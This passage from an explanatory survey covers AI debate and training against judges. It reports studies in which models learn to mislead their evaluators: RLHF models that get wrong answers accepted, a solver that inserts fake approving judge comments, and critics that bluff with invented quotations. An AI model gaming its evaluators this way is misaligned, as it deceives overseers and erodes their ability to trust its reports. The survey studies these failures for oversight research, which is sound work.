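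In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the true answer was also the one the AI favoured. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate a model's beliefs from the truth by using questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeating each question in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which each model gave a stable answer, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated both sides of each question before another AI, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

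All four models won more often when they argued for their stated beliefs. But when the researchers asked GPT-5-chat to compare individual arguments by the same model about the same question, it preferred the ones made against that model's beliefs, though it was not told which were which. It judged these arguments clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the other side.

Carro and colleagues suggest that a model may have to build a more elaborate case for a view it does not hold, as people sometimes do when they lie. That could explain the ratings, but not why the better-rated arguments lost. A simpler explanation is that the debate judge often favored one side before reading the arguments. It chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating and in whichever order it read their arguments. If the debaters shared many of the judge's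 opinions, which is likely for models with similar training, a model arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for the side the judge already favored.

The order of speaking affected this judge too. When the models took turns instead of writing at the same time, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. People judging the detective debates had leaned towards the first speaker. To remove either bias, a designer would have to run each debate in both orders or have both sides write at once.

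Carro and colleagues see the debate results as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The results are at most evidence that a model does better when it is sincere, which helps the truth only where the model's belief is right. No people judged these debates, so it is also unknown whether a human judge would notice any difference between an AI's sincere and insincere arguments.

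## 2026: Training AI systems to win a judge's verdict

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but in most of the debate experiments so far, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. A judge's biases matter more in training than in a single debate, because training reinforces whatever wins, even if it wins only slightly more often.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how a difference of degree in the judge becomes "a rule in the student", the system being trained. Suppose a confident closing line raises the chance of approval from 50% to 55%. In a single debate, the line would change the verdict about one time in 20. Suppose also that a system starts by using the line in 1% of its answers, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of using it by 55/50, or 1.1. The system uses the line in about 54% of its answers after 50 rounds,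 and in more than 99% after 100. Real training algorithms are more complicated but have the same tendency.

One such habit does limited damage, but training keeps every trick that works. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias consistently raises the scores of answers with certain features, while noise averages out over many answers because it doesn't favour any particular kind. In reward hacking, training increases the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls.

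Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using one AI model to stand in for human raters' true preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that they found a system's true score rose at first and then declined as training moved the system further from its starting point.

### Training on human approval

When developers train a language model on human ratings, a second model usually learns to predict the ratings, and the main model learns to score well with the predictor. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes a model more correct or only more convincing. They trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long stories taken from the collection used in the earlier debate experiments. Then 35 people had three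 minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

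Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Before training, the evidence the reading model invented was sometimes nonsensical, but afterwards evaluators found it convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long on these answers as on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question how much this reveals about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the model giving the rewards in the reading task never saw the story, and that the model in training saw only the beginning. In 86% to 88% of cases, the beginning did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could improve only by making its answers sound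 correct.

Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They tested this for only one of the two reading rewards and did not repeat the test with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld information deliberately, because real evaluators often cannot check everything. Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence about supervisors who cannot check an answer than about those who can. It probably still exaggerates the problem, since a more capable AI would often know the answer that the model in their experiment had to guess.

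### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Debate is supposed to help by giving the judge an opponent's objections. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* recalls that earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Its own debaters had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead let the AI choose its own answer, so that training could improve the answer itself. They used problems like those in American mathematics competitions:

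1. The solver works on a problem in private, then writes out a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution and attacks it.
3. A weaker AI judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

One model played both the solver and the critic and learned from both roles. The judge was frozen, so it did not learn during training. On its own, it could solve about 67% of the problems, slightly more than the solver could at the start of training, but the solver soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver for being right.

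The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth. The MCC uses four counts: right solutions that the judge accepts (TP) or rejects (FN), and wrong solutions that it accepts (FP) or rejects (TN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1, and one that accepts solutions at random scores about 0, however many it accepts. The sign of reward hacking is that the reward, here the judge's approval rate, rises while the MCC falls. Suppose that early in training, 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones. Later only 65 are right, but the judge accepts 63 of those and 28 of the wrong ones. The approval rate has risen from 69% to 91%, while the solutions' accuracy has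 fallen from 70% to 65% and the MCC from 0.69 to 0.28.

Kenton and colleagues found this pattern when they trained the solver without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The table gives peak accuracy on problems kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
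|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on correct answers gives a rough upper limit, so the researchers asked how much of the gap the critic closed:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The gain is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important. A developer without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and may train past that point. However, some of the stability may come from slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver.

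### What the solver and the critic learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an imaginary critic into its solutions, and it was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on top of a secretary's pile in numbered order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come next and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The judge accepted the solver's solution, which included approving remarks from the imaginary critic and the comment "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win."

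As training went on, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge had not changed. Confident advisers in Sah's experiment had similarly made people less willing to check. Tricks that discourage checking also work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical method helps with only some. Kenton and colleagues found that training with rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than training with rewards for correct answers. They concluded that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve problems correctly.

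The solver did not develop the same tricks when it faced a critic, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because it earned more reward by attacking. The solver also learned to ignore its instructions. When the researchers told it to give convincing wrong answers, it still reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

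Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, because they would discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. This is reasonable as long as the judge believes real objections more often than invented ones. But even a critic that can recognise a correct solution may struggle to convince the judge. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic on two tasks. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but improved slowly at persuading the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

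### Word limits for the critic

Debate training worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. If the judge sides with the critic every time, right and wrong solutions both get no reward, so training doesn't push the solver toward the right ones.

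Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, restored the balance. All four debate runs in the main result used limits in this range, and the solver's accuracy was similar in each. At 150 words, however, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated.

A word limit, which Khan and colleagues had also used, removes one way to win without substance, but it also restricts substantive arguments. A subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, and a judge may not believe a compressed explanation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They also think that critics will probably hack the judge unless something restrains them, so their results support debate with a carefully balanced set of rules rather than debate in general.

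When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting it to 50 words, the critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the stronger judge, although the replies included rhetoric such as capital letters and accusations against the critic.

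Two remedies that did not use a critic failed. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the solver learned to hack the judge faster. When the solver had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell further.

### Why similar experiments disagree

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics in much the same way, with a solver, a critic and a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Even a judge that rejects most solutions can help the solver improve if it rejects wrong ones more often than correct ones.

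Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the problems. Their model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions, whereas the model that Wells and colleagues started with could already solve most of its easier set. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team weakened its model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also used different models and judges. The critic models in Kenton and colleagues' experiments had misled the judge too before the researchers imposed word limits, so the limits may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems.

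It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training in 2026 by generating many solutions and choosing the ones a judge rated highest. On ten programming problems, choosing more selectively made the solutions more likely to win the judge's verdict but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than having no critic.

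Selection is a weaker test than training because it can choose only among answers the model already produces. Training can build up a habit across problems, as it did with the fake comments from Kenton's solver. A fixed critic may therefore be enough at first but fail once the solver has learned to get past it. Selection against a judge is also not always harmful, since it raised accuracy on a set of visual puzzles by about 20 points even without a critic.

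### Human judges and questions without known answers

The judge in Kenton's experiments was an AI, and people may have different weaknesses. A person would probably notice if a solution contained fake remarks from the judge, but longer explanations and jargon may still sway them. Carro and colleagues found gains in human accuracy, which give some reason for optimism, but their debaters were not training to exploit their human judges.

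Mathematics also suits debate unusually well because the judge can check a disputed step for itself, much as Trouche's students could check the argument about Linda. Kenton's judge could also solve most of the problems alone, so the gap in ability was much smaller than it might be between people and a far more capable AI. But the task was harder than it had to be, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, and flawed reasoning can still reach the right one. After finding an error, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself.

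Questions about policy or the quality of research may have no known correct answers with which to measure the MCC, so reward hacking would be harder to detect. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied training for such tasks, using a stronger AI judge in place of correct answers. Systems trained against judges that reason before deciding also scored well with the stronger judge, but did so by learning to write answers that fool AI judges. These answers also scored highly on a widely used public benchmark, so a developer who relied on either score would have concluded that the training had worked.
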